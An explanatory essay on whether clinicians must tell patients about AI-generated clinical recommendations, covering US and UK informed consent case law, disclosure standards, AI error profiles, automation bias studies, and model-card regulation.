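# Informed consent and AI-generated clinical recommendations

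## What is informed consent, and where does AI enter clinical decisions?

Informed consent is the legal and ethical requirement that a patient agree to care after hearing what they need to know to decide. The law on it developed largely in response to surgeons who did not tell patients the risks of their operations. Clinicians now also act on diagnoses, risk estimates and treatment proposals that artificial intelligence (AI) produces, often without telling the patient. It is unsettled whether not telling them breaches the duty to obtain informed consent.

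*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) begins with a man who has prostate cancer. His two main options in the United States are active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumor and hold off treating it, and radical prostatectomy, in which a surgeon removes the prostate. His doctor recommends surgery and explains at length the steps of the operation, the benefit of eliminating the tumor, and the risks of erectile dysfunction and urinary incontinence. She does not mention that she reached her recommendation using an AI system that had analyzed his age, tumor size, and other details in his electronic health record.

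The doctor has done well by the usual measure of a consent conversation, since the patient knows what the operation involves and what may go wrong. But he does not know where the advice came from, so he has no reason to ask how often such advice is wrong for men like him. Cohen also considers a doctor who overrules the AI without telling the patient. After reviewing the US case law, Cohen tentatively concluded that in most cases a doctor who does not mention the AI does not violate the law of informed consent. Four years later, Cohen and Slottje (2024) still described uncertainties about AI under the existing rules in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*.

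### From battery to negligence

The oldest consent cases concerned surgeons who operated without permission. Courts treated such operations as battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without their consent. The most famous case is *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital*, decided by the Court of Appeals of New York in 1914. Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Doctors found a lump and, on her account, told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but said there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

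The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted Schloendorff, but the appeal court had to take her story as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the wrong she described was trespass and not merely negligence, since an adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants.

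Battery fits cases where a patient refused treatment better than cases where a patient agreed to it and later suffered a complication that nobody had mentioned. The LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent* gives 1957 as the traditional starting date for claims over undisclosed risks. That year, in the *Salgo* case, a California appeal court appeared to accept that a doctor could be liable for withholding important information beyond the nature of the procedure. For some years afterwards, courts disagreed about whether to call this battery or negligence.

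California's highest court faced this choice in the case of a patient named Ralph Cobbs, who had surgery for a duodenal ulcer in 1964. His surgeon explained the operation but none of its inherent risks, and several of them then occurred. An artery at his spleen bled, and the surgeon had to remove the spleen, which happens in roughly 5 percent of such operations. Cobbs then developed a new ulcer and had half of his stomach removed in a third operation. He bled again when a suture dissolved too early.

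The Supreme Court of California's *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972) reserved battery for the doctor who performs an operation to which the patient has not agreed. Cobbs had received exactly the operation he agreed to. His complaint was about what the surgeon had left out, and that made it a matter of negligence. (The court also threw out his $23,800 verdict and ordered a new trial, because it could not tell whether the jury had blamed the surgeon for poor surgery, of which there was too little evidence, or for poor disclosure.)

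The court described the practical consequences of treating the claim as battery or negligence. A patient who sues for battery needs no expert to testify about what doctors customarily disclose. A doctor found liable for battery may owe punitive damages, and malpractice insurance might not cover them. In a negligence suit, most courts at the time let the doctor argue in defense that the local medical community did not require the disclosure.

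Cohen's prostate patient is in much the same position as Cobbs. He had the operation he agreed to, from the doctor he expected, so he would most likely have to sue in negligence. Cohen, drawing on the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson, lists what he would then need to show:

1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, in violation of the governing standard.
2. That risk materialized.
3. The patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would not have gone ahead had they known of it.
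4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused the failure.

This list is meant for cases in which the missing information is a risk of the treatment, so it fits an AI case poorly. The prostate patient's doctor warned him about incontinence but didn't tell him the source of her advice. If he becomes incontinent, he has suffered a harm that she disclosed.

The duty is also narrower than the word "informed" suggests. *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024) explains the consent rules in a new Restatement that Hall helped draft. Restatements are influential summaries of US law published by the American Law Institute. Under these rules, a doctor's liability depends on whether they made reasonable efforts to convey the information, and a patient's failure to understand it does not by itself mean the doctor breached the duty. Hall reasons that negligence law sets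 a minimum standard of conduct, and that courts are badly placed to reconstruct a conversation from years earlier.

What a clinician must disclose depends on where they practice. The professional-practice standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in the circumstances, while the material-risk standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A US federal appeals court set out the material-risk standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), and the UK Supreme Court adopted a version of it in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

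US states are roughly evenly divided between the material-risk and professional-practice standards. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) found that, as of 2002, 25 states and the District of Columbia used the material-risk standard, 23 states used the professional-practice standard, and Colorado and Georgia mixed the two. Two decades later, Hall still found an almost even split, with no clear trend toward either standard.

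Some evidence suggests that the choice of standard affects how often patients win consent cases. Studdert and colleagues analyzed 714 jury verdicts in such cases from 25 states. Patients won 27 percent of the time in material-risk states and 17 percent in professional-practice states. In other malpractice cases, patients won at nearly the same rate in the two groups of states (36 and 37 percent), so the gap does not seem to come from juries that favor patients in general. Hall, however, cites early studies that found few differences in how doctors talk to patients under the two standards. Both findings could be right, because the verdicts come only from disputes that reached a jury, which involve a small and unusual sample of medical conversations.

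### What "consent for AI" can mean

People use "consent for AI" to mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. The first is consent to the treatment itself, as when a patient agrees to have his prostate removed. The second is disclosure of AI's part in the advice, which raises the question of whether the doctor has to say that software produced or shaped her recommendation. The third is permission to process personal data, for instance to run a patient's health record through a company's program.

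Complying with data protection law does not establish informed consent to treatment. A European hospital may have a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, for running a patient's record through the software, and the surgeon may still not mention it to the patient. Signing a privacy form on arrival does not tell the patient that a program recommended surgery over surveillance. Data protection has its own rules and remedies, so what follows covers only the treatment and the advice behind it.

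A clinician can tell a patient that AI played a part in the advice without asking them to agree to its use. This is notification, and the patient keeps the ordinary right to refuse the treatment or seek a second opinion.

AI can also help with the consent process itself, even for an operation that a surgeon recommended without using AI. Researchers have tested chatbots that explain operations and language models that rewrite consent forms in plainer words.

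### What the AI does

Most of the systems at issue use machine learning. Developers fit a program to many past cases, such as scans with known diagnoses, and the program estimates the answer for a new patient. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text. Koliou and colleagues warn against letting a language model make up an individual patient's risk, because people can mistake a fluent answer for a risk estimate that somebody has checked against real outcomes.

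The type of technology matters less for consent than the job it does, and there are roughly four jobs to consider.

At the low end, AI is background software. An MRI scanner may use a neural network to remove noise from an image before a radiologist reads it and makes the diagnosis. Koliou and colleagues think that routine grammar editing of text a clinician has already approved may not need individual disclosure. Noise removal seems similar, though not quite as harmless, because it could in principle remove a real detail from the image.

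AI can also be one input among several, as when a surgeon consults a risk score. Koliou and colleagues describe models that combine laboratory results, imaging, frailty and other illnesses to estimate a patient's chance of complications, readmission or death. In a study of 111,888 operations, such models were good at distinguishing patients who had certain complications from those who did not. The surgeon still has to choose a treatment, because a forecast of how a patient will fare does not identify the best one. Outside surgery, Cohen describes a 2019 model that searched health records for men at high risk of contracting HIV, so that their doctors could consider them for PrEP, a preventive drug.

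AI also enters clinical decisions through recommendations that the clinician usually adopts. The prostate case is an example if the doctor tends to follow the system's recommendations. Koliou and colleagues describe a hypothetical 2026 equivalent for patients considering colorectal surgery. The tool begins as a leaflet, gains a chatbot, then gives each patient an individual estimate of complications, and finally ranks the reasonable treatments. They place ranking at the highest of their five levels of clinical influence because it can shape the choice of treatment. They conclude that current evidence does not support AI-directed treatment choice.

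An AI program can go from being one input to the usual answer without any change to its code. Cohen notes that a hospital might treat the AI's output as information only, or as a default that a doctor can depart from only by documenting the decision, consulting a colleague or going before a committee. An insurer might pay only for the treatment the AI recommended. In all of these arrangements, the doctor formally keeps full discretion. For that reason, Koliou and colleagues classify a tool by the most influential function it has in actual use, and they do not lower its level even if a clinician reviews the output.

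AI's last job is to make a decision without a clinician. The standard example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration allowed to be marketed in 2018. It screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Staff in a primary care office take the images, and the software tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. The agency's review included a trial with 900 participants, in which the device performed well at detecting disease that was more than mild.

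### Care that falls outside the duty

Much of this advice doesn't involve surgery, which puts it outside informed consent law in some US states. Cohen notes that these states legally require consent only for surgery or other invasive procedures. A doctor there who recommends PrEP partly because a model flagged the patient would have no legal duty to obtain informed consent, but might have one if the model had recommended an operation.

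In New York, by contrast, the statute published by the State Senate lets a patient sue for lack of informed consent over any non-emergency treatment, procedure or surgery, but over a diagnostic procedure only if it involved "invasion or disruption of the integrity of the body". The statute would therefore cover a course of tablets proposed by an AI system, but probably not an AI system's reading of a retinal photograph, because taking a photograph does not invade the body.

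The new Restatement instead attaches the duty to a "course of treatment", invasive or not, which Hall presents as a deliberate move away from discrete invasive acts. The American Law Institute announced in *Torts* (2024) that its members had approved the medical malpractice volume on May 17 of that year. Courts often follow Restatements but do not have to, and a state with a statute like New York's would need its legislature to change the rule.

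Even the Restatement draft leaves a gap when an AI screening program wrongly clears a patient, who then gets no treatment. Hall reports that most courts, including those in material-risk states, handle a failure to treat as ordinary malpractice rather than a failure of consent, and the draft took no position on whether they should. It did require consent where the provider "continues to examine or test the patient". So if the AI in Cohen's example had recommended active surveillance, the repeated tests would probably have brought that advice within the duty to obtain consent, but a patient cleared by a single retinal scan might have no consent claim.

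Past litigation offers little help with such cases. Of the consent verdicts that Studdert and colleagues studied, 88 percent concerned surgery.

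## What is an AI tool's error profile, and what can a clinician know of it?

If the prostate patient in Cohen's example had asked how often the AI gave bad advice to men like him, his doctor would have needed to know the tool's error profile, meaning how often it errs, in which direction, for which patients and with what consequences. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because if 1 percent of people have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99 percent of the time but misses every case.

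### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. To calculate either figure, researchers must already know who has the condition. A patient with a new test result doesn't know whether she has it, so she wants the probability that the result is correct. This probability is called the predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is.

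Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 1 percent of them have. The tool's sensitivity is 90 percent and its specificity is 92 percent. Of the 100 people with the disease, it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 people without the disease, it wrongly flags 8 percent, or 792. Only about 10 percent of the 882 people it flags have the disease. If a specialist clinic uses the same tool on patients of whom 10 percent have the disease, about 56 percent of those it flags have the disease.

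| Per 10,000 people | 1% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 792 | 720 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 10% | about 56% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The software is identical in both columns. A doctor therefore can't apply a predictive value from a manufacturer's study to her own patients unless the disease is about as common among them. The table also uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, but these may vary between groups of patients. For example, people referred to a specialist often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

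An AI tool can miss a case, which may delay treatment, or raise a false alarm, which may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alarm. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But a doctor can't work out from an AUC how many cases the tool misses at the threshold her hospital uses.

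### Calibration and subgroups

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives each of 200 surgical patients a 10 percent chance of a complication, about 20 of them should have one. If 40 do, the tool has understated the risk by half. Its AUC could still be excellent, because halving every patient's risk doesn't change how they rank. Poor calibration is a particular problem for consent, since a surgeon may repeat the tool's number to the patient.

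A tool may also work better for some patients than for others. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people with the disease in the screening example belong to a group in which the tool finds only 15 of the 20, a sensitivity of 75 percent. If it finds 75 of the other 80, its overall sensitivity is still 90 percent. A doctor who knows only the overall figure would think the tool has a 10 percent chance of missing a patient in this group who has the disease, when the true chance is 25 percent.

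In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) warns that overall statistical gains can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Berz argues that a tool's better average performance should not by itself legally oblige doctors to use it.

The subgroup that affects a patient's risk of an AI error may be defined by the clinic's scanner rather than the patient's body. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) reports that models trained on images from one manufacturer's full-size machines often lose several percentage points of AUC on images from handheld devices or from another manufacturer.

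### Errors of language models

Sensitivity and specificity suit tools that sort patients into two groups. A language model writes free text, and these measures don't capture some of its errors.

An AI tool can fabricate a finding. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of its responses. The cardiologists often described these hallucinations as mild. In one case the model assumed the patient's sex, and in another it reported a feature of the heart muscle that the MRI findings did not explicitly mention.

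A model can also omit something important, such as a patient's use of blood thinners. Omissions may be harder to catch than fabrications, because the doctor has no suspicious sentence to check against the record.

A model can give different answers to the same case, partly because models usually generate text with some randomness and partly because of what the doctor types in. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared the diagnoses that 21 models gave on their own with those they gave after receiving a clinician's comments. All 21 listed the correct diagnosis among their top three more often when the comments were expert, and less often when the comments were deliberately misleading. A language model's published error rate therefore depends partly on who used it in the study. A doctor who types in a mistaken hunch may receive an answer that supports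 it.

### Pathway risk

In most of the uses at issue here, the AI and a doctor both contribute to the patient's care, so the patient faces pathway risk, the risk from the whole process of care. In the screening example, the AI alone misses 10 of the 100 people with the disease. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20, and doctors working with the AI miss 15. Because nobody is treated on the AI's output alone, the useful comparison for a patient with the disease is between a 15 percent chance of a miss with the AI and a 20 percent chance without it.

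Doctors with the AI miss more cases than the AI does alone, perhaps because they dismiss some of its correct alarms. If they notice 2 of the 10 cases it missed but dismiss 7 of its 90 correct alarms, they miss 15 cases in total. Correct alarms are easy to dismiss when nine alarms in ten are false. Doctors may also dismiss most of the 792 false alarms, in which case the AI's specificity makes it look more harmful than it is. A full comparison would count unnecessary biopsies as well as missed cases.

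The comparison can reverse for the group in which the AI's sensitivity is 75 percent. Suppose doctors working alone do equally well for everyone, so they miss 4 of the 20 people in this group. The AI misses 5. With the AI, the doctors notice 1 of those misses but dismiss 1 correct alarm, so they also miss 5.

| People with the disease | Missed by doctors alone | Missed by doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|
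| Group with 75% sensitivity (20 people) | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone else (80 people) | 16 | 10 |
| Total (100 people) | 20 | 15 |

The AI prevents five misses overall but makes care slightly worse for one group. This result depends on how well the doctors do alone. If they would have missed 7 of the 20 without help, the AI might have improved care for this group too. Low sensitivity in a subgroup is a reason to look for pathway data, but it doesn't by itself prove that the AI harms anyone.

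Trials with doctors confirm that using an accurate tool does not necessarily make them as accurate as the tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

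Later trials were more favorable to doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors with AI still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

A doctor and an AI can also do better together than either does alone. Kumar and Blaivas describe a study of 649 thyroid nodules in which an algorithm and radiologists each had an AUC of 0.70. The algorithm was better at identifying harmless nodules, and the radiologists were better at finding dangerous ones. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.76 and reduced recommendations for needle biopsy by 17 percent without lowering sensitivity. Similarly, in the cardiology trial, cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations, and cardiologists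 who used it made fewer errors overall. A patient told only that the model hallucinates in 6.5 percent of its responses could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the doctor should stop using it.

### Automation bias

These benefits depend on doctors noticing when the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described this bias in aviation. They later found it among clinicians who used decision-support software.

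*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination, then chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 of the clinicians saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The researchers chose three of those six because the AI had made at least one potentially harmful prediction in each.

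On the diagnoses that the AI nearly always got wrong, clinicians without AI chose the correct treatment 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for clinicians who saw the AI's predictions. The other 134 clinicians instead saw a message that the AI was deferring to them, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. But they failed to give a needed treatment more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. An AI that declines to answer can apparently still affect a doctor's judgment.

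The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the drop from 62 to 50 percent. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the clinicians who saw the deferral message did their cases in the same order and lost less accuracy. A bigger limitation is that half of the AI cases contained an error by design, so the experiment measured how much harm a wrong prediction does but not how often a patient would encounter one.

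*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a better idea of that frequency. It reports a randomized crossover trial in which the same pathologists read slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 went from right to wrong because the pathologist adopted the AI's error, so the 93 matches overstate automation bias. The AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

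The two experiments are compatible. Wrong AI advice misleads clinicians, but it harms few patients when the tool is rarely wrong. The 81 shared errors still matter, because a patient who hears that a computer has checked the diagnosis may assume that the AI and the pathologist make different mistakes.

The pathologists' result may not hold for less accurate tools or more hurried readers. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an automation bias rate of 7 percent, counting cases in which a participant abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make these cases more common but seemed to make their effects worse.

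Inexperienced doctors seem to be more easily misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. More recently, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that radiology residents chose the right next step for breast patients in 84 percent of assessments when the AI estimate was correct, and in 67 percent when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Residents early in their training lost the most diagnostic accuracy.

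Inexperienced doctors may also have the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. It warns that these readers benefit most from a correct alert but can also be harmed most by an incorrect one. The pathway risk of a given tool can therefore differ between a senior specialist during the day and a resident on a night shift, even though the tool's own error rate is the same.

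### What a clinician can find out

A doctor can tell patients only what she can find out. In the United States, she can read the summaries that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for devices it has cleared or newly classified. These generally describe the device's intended use and testing. The quality of the evidence varies. Kumar and Blaivas list representative evidence for ultrasound AI products in 16 clinical uses, most of which the FDA has cleared. For six of the 16, the only evidence they list comes from the manufacturers. Such studies may be sound, but the manufacturer has an interest in the result and usually chooses the patients and the comparison.

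The FDA's device review also doesn't cover many of the predictive tools in electronic health records, such as some sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. A rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services finalized in December 2023 covered part of this gap (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified health record software had to give users 31 "source attributes", a kind of information sheet often called a model card.

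In principle, the sheet was close to an error profile. It covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data behind it, and how well it performed in validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the tool's sheet had to list uses for which the tool was not intended, and that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the sheet to a nutrition label. But it was for the software's users, and the rule did not require anyone to show it to patients.

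HHS is now withdrawing this requirement. Healthcare Dive reported that its health technology office, ONC, proposed removing the model cards, arguing that it had "no publicly available evidence" that they had improved patient care. The final rule followed in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists ONC's other reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

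A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers of model cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right, and it weakens ONC's argument that few people read the cards. A doctor who never opens a model card still benefits if a hospital committee reads it and rejects a tool that was tested on patients unlike the hospital's own.

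The new rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement remains in the regulations until then. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that this frees them from federal audits of whether they monitor a model for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change. Hospitals can still demand all of this information in their contracts, but a small clinic with little bargaining power may find that difficult.

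The EU's AI Act places transparency duties on companies before their tools reach the market. Writing about English law, Berz proposes that doctors should have facts about a tool before anyone adopts it, and help with interpreting each output once it is in use. Model cards could supply only the facts about the tool. A doctor could learn from one that a sepsis alert had a certain sensitivity, but not why it went off for a particular patient.

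Doctors can also read published validation studies. The most useful are external validations, which test a tool on patients from somewhere other than where its developers trained it, and performance often drops in these tests. Kumar and Blaivas give the example of EchoNet-Dynamic, a program that estimates what fraction of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its average error was 4.1 percentage points in the original test and 6.0 on outside data. An error of 6.0 points is still good, but a doctor who had read only the original figure would be overconfident in the program.

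A hospital can also audit a tool on its own patients. It might run the tool silently for some months and compare its outputs with the patients' later outcomes. This is probably the best way to check calibration and overall performance locally, but it is a poor way to check small subgroups. In the screening example, the hospital had to screen 10,000 people to find 20 with the disease in the group that the tool served badly. If the tool caught 15 of those 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 53 to 89 percent. The hospital could not tell whether the tool caught nearly as large a share of cases in this group as in everyone else, or only about half. It may also never learn about the missed cases, because people whom a tool has cleared often have no further tests.

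Hospitals can also record how often clinicians overrule a tool. Such records exist for a Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen requests for insurance approval. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, but 84 percent were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. These decisions were about payment, not diagnosis, but anyone who knew only the AI's approval rate would have greatly underestimated how many requests were approved. The records became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

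Even a careful doctor will usually lack reliable results for patients like the one in front of her, as well as evidence comparing how such patients fare with and without the AI. Published trials rarely test the exact tool she uses with similar clinicians and a similar mix of patients. She may be able to say truthfully that the tool found 90 percent of cases in its manufacturer's study without knowing whether using it helps her own patients.

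## Does the professional-practice standard require disclosure?

About half of US states judge a doctor's disclosure by what other doctors would have told the patient. The leading American case concerned Irma Natanson, who had a breast removed in May 1955 because of cancer. The cancer showed no sign of having spread, but as a precaution her surgeon sent her to John Kline, a radiologist in Wichita, Kansas, for treatment with radioactive cobalt. She lost skin, cartilage and bone from parts of her chest. Kline testified that he had known he was "taking a chance" with the treatment. Natanson and her husband testified that he had not mentioned any danger.

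A jury found for Kline, but the trial judge had not instructed it on his failure to warn Natanson. The Supreme Court of Kansas ordered a new trial in 1960, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal Foundations*. Natanson had wanted the judge to tell jurors that a doctor must disclose any hazard he knows of. The court thought this too broad and limited the duty to the disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make under the same or similar circumstances".

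The Supreme Court of Kansas explained how a patient proves a breach in its second *Natanson v. Kline* opinion (1960), which denied a rehearing. Ordinary witnesses can testify about what the doctor said, but the patient needs medical experts to show that a reasonable practitioner would have said more. Natanson did not need an expert because Kline had given no explanation and nothing in the record suggested that this was accepted practice.

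An English trial three years earlier had produced a rule that protects doctors even more. A psychiatric patient named Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, and the convulsions fractured both of his hip sockets. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, reports his complaint that the hospital had not given him a relaxant drug, held him down or warned him of any risk. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, one of the expert psychiatrists always warned his patients, while several others thought it unnecessary to mention fractures.

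Bolam lost his case. Under the test now named after him, a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper. A patient can therefore lose even if most doctors would have warned him, as long as a respectable minority would not have.

### Where the standard still governs

In the UK, *Montgomery* ended the Bolam test for deciding which risks a doctor must disclose, but *McCulloch* later kept it for deciding which alternative treatments are reasonable. The professional-practice standard therefore matters most in the United States. USLegal, a legal reference site, lists Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York and North Carolina among the states that use it.

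Wisconsin abandoned the professional-practice standard and later returned to it. Since at least 1975, its courts had asked what a reasonable patient would want to know, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients*. *2013 Wisconsin Act 111* replaced that test with a "reasonable physician standard". Under this standard, a doctor need only disclose what a reasonable physician in the same or a similar specialty "would know and disclose under the circumstances", according to a summary by the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance.

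The word "know" could matter a great deal for AI. If few physicians in a specialty know how often an AI tool is wrong, a Wisconsin patient will struggle to show that her doctor should have told her its error rate.

It may also be unclear which doctor has to make the disclosure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Hubbard v. Neuman* suggests that the duty can extend to a physician who did not perform the treatment (Hall Render, *Wisconsin Supreme Court*, 2025). An oncologist who used AI to recommend an operation might then owe the patient a disclosure even though a surgeon performed the operation.

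### The bootstrap problem

A standard based on what doctors do is hard to apply to AI, which they have only just begun to use. Cohen calls this a bootstrap problem because there is no settled practice to show what a reasonable practitioner would disclose about AI. Cohen adds that professional practice changes slowly, so the standard tends to work against the disclosure of any new technology.

The lack of a custom hurts the patient more than the doctor. The patient has the burden of proof, so she must find an expert willing to testify that reasonable practitioners would have mentioned the AI. Under the Bolam test, the doctor would only need to show that a responsible group of colleagues also would not have mentioned it.

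*Natanson* suggests that the standard can require disclosure even before a custom of disclosing exists. Cobalt treatment was new, and the Wichita hospital had installed its machine only about four months before Natanson's treatment began, but the court did not wait for radiologists to develop a custom. It reasoned that patients could not be expected to know the dangers of cobalt unless a radiologist told them, and much the same is true of AI. The rule's wording also allows an expert to testify that a reasonable practitioner would disclose something that most practitioners currently leave out. In practice, though, the evidence is often about habit, and Studdert and colleagues describe it as testimony on what physicians "customarily convey".

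But Kline said nothing about a danger he knew his treatment posed. The doctor in Cohen's prostate example explains the risks of surgery at length and leaves out only the source of her advice. A court probably would not treat that as total silence, so her patient would need an expert witness.

### Is AI like a textbook?

In the absence of a custom, Cohen compares AI to the other inputs to a doctor's reasoning. A doctor who recommends an operation may be drawing on a half-remembered lecture, what colleagues did during her residency, recent journal articles and her last 30 patients. The law does not require her to recite any of this, and most patients would find it odd if she did. Cohen therefore thinks a duty to disclose AI fits poorly with the professional-practice standard.

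The comparison to a journal article is convincing when a doctor asks a language model to summarize the guidelines on prostate cancer, but much less so when the AI recommends surgery for a particular man. An article contains nothing about him, so his doctor has to decide whether he resembles the patients in the study and whether its results should change his treatment. A system that has analyzed his age, tumor and health record has already done some of that work. The AI is still something like an article if the doctor reaches her own view and then checks it against the AI's, but if she adopts the AI's answer, it is closer to the opinion of a colleague who has seen his file.

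Medical regulators already treat AI recommendations differently from journal articles. Doctors do not normally have to write a note each time they disagree with an article. But in April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national federation of the boards that license and discipline US doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which says a doctor who departs from an AI's recommended treatment should document the reason. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026) gives similar advice for departures that have significant implications for the patient.

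A laboratory test is a better comparison, because its result concerns one patient. A workgroup of 17 physician executives made this comparison while the American Medical Association (AMA) was drafting its policy on AI. According to AMA (2024), the workgroup thought a doctor would probably tell a patient which tests she was ordering and why, but probably wouldn't explain that she chose a test for its sensitivity or specificity. The workgroup was arguing against blanket disclosure of AI, but it recommended disclosure where the use of AI is clinically significant.

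I think the comparison supports more disclosure than the workgroup drew from it.

If doctors treated an AI recommendation like a blood test, the prostate patient would learn that his doctor had consulted an AI system and why, but not how often the system was wrong.

### What doctors disclose now

There is little direct evidence of what clinicians tell patients about AI. The AMA workgroup observed that physicians do not document every tool they use in every procedure, but this was the impression of a small group of executives, some of whom oversaw AI at their own organizations. The American College of Physicians has noted that patients may or may not be told when older software helps read their electrocardiograms and mammograms, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. A doctor who said nothing about AI could probably find an honest expert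 to testify that many competent colleagues do the same.

Professional bodies now advise doctors to disclose more. Under a policy that AMA delegates adopted in November 2024, the use of AI that affects medical decisions at the point of care should be "disclosed and documented to both physicians and/or patients". Read literally, the "and/or" might make it enough to tell the physician. The AMA's ethical code is clearer, since it obliges physicians to inform patients about "tools that influence treatment recommendations and care".

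The AMA also distinguishes disclosure from informed consent, which it associates with paperwork and delay. It says that disclosure means the "when" and not the "what". Its policy does list many facts about a tool's validation and limitations, but it expects developers to give these to physicians and other buyers. The policy was still current in spring 2026, when *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprinted it.

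The AMA expects more openness from insurers. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates at the AMA's 2026 annual meeting backed laws that would require a health plan to give patients the clinical logic and sources of any AI tool it used to refuse them coverage. Henry mentions no comparable proposal for doctors to tell patients how often a clinical tool errs.

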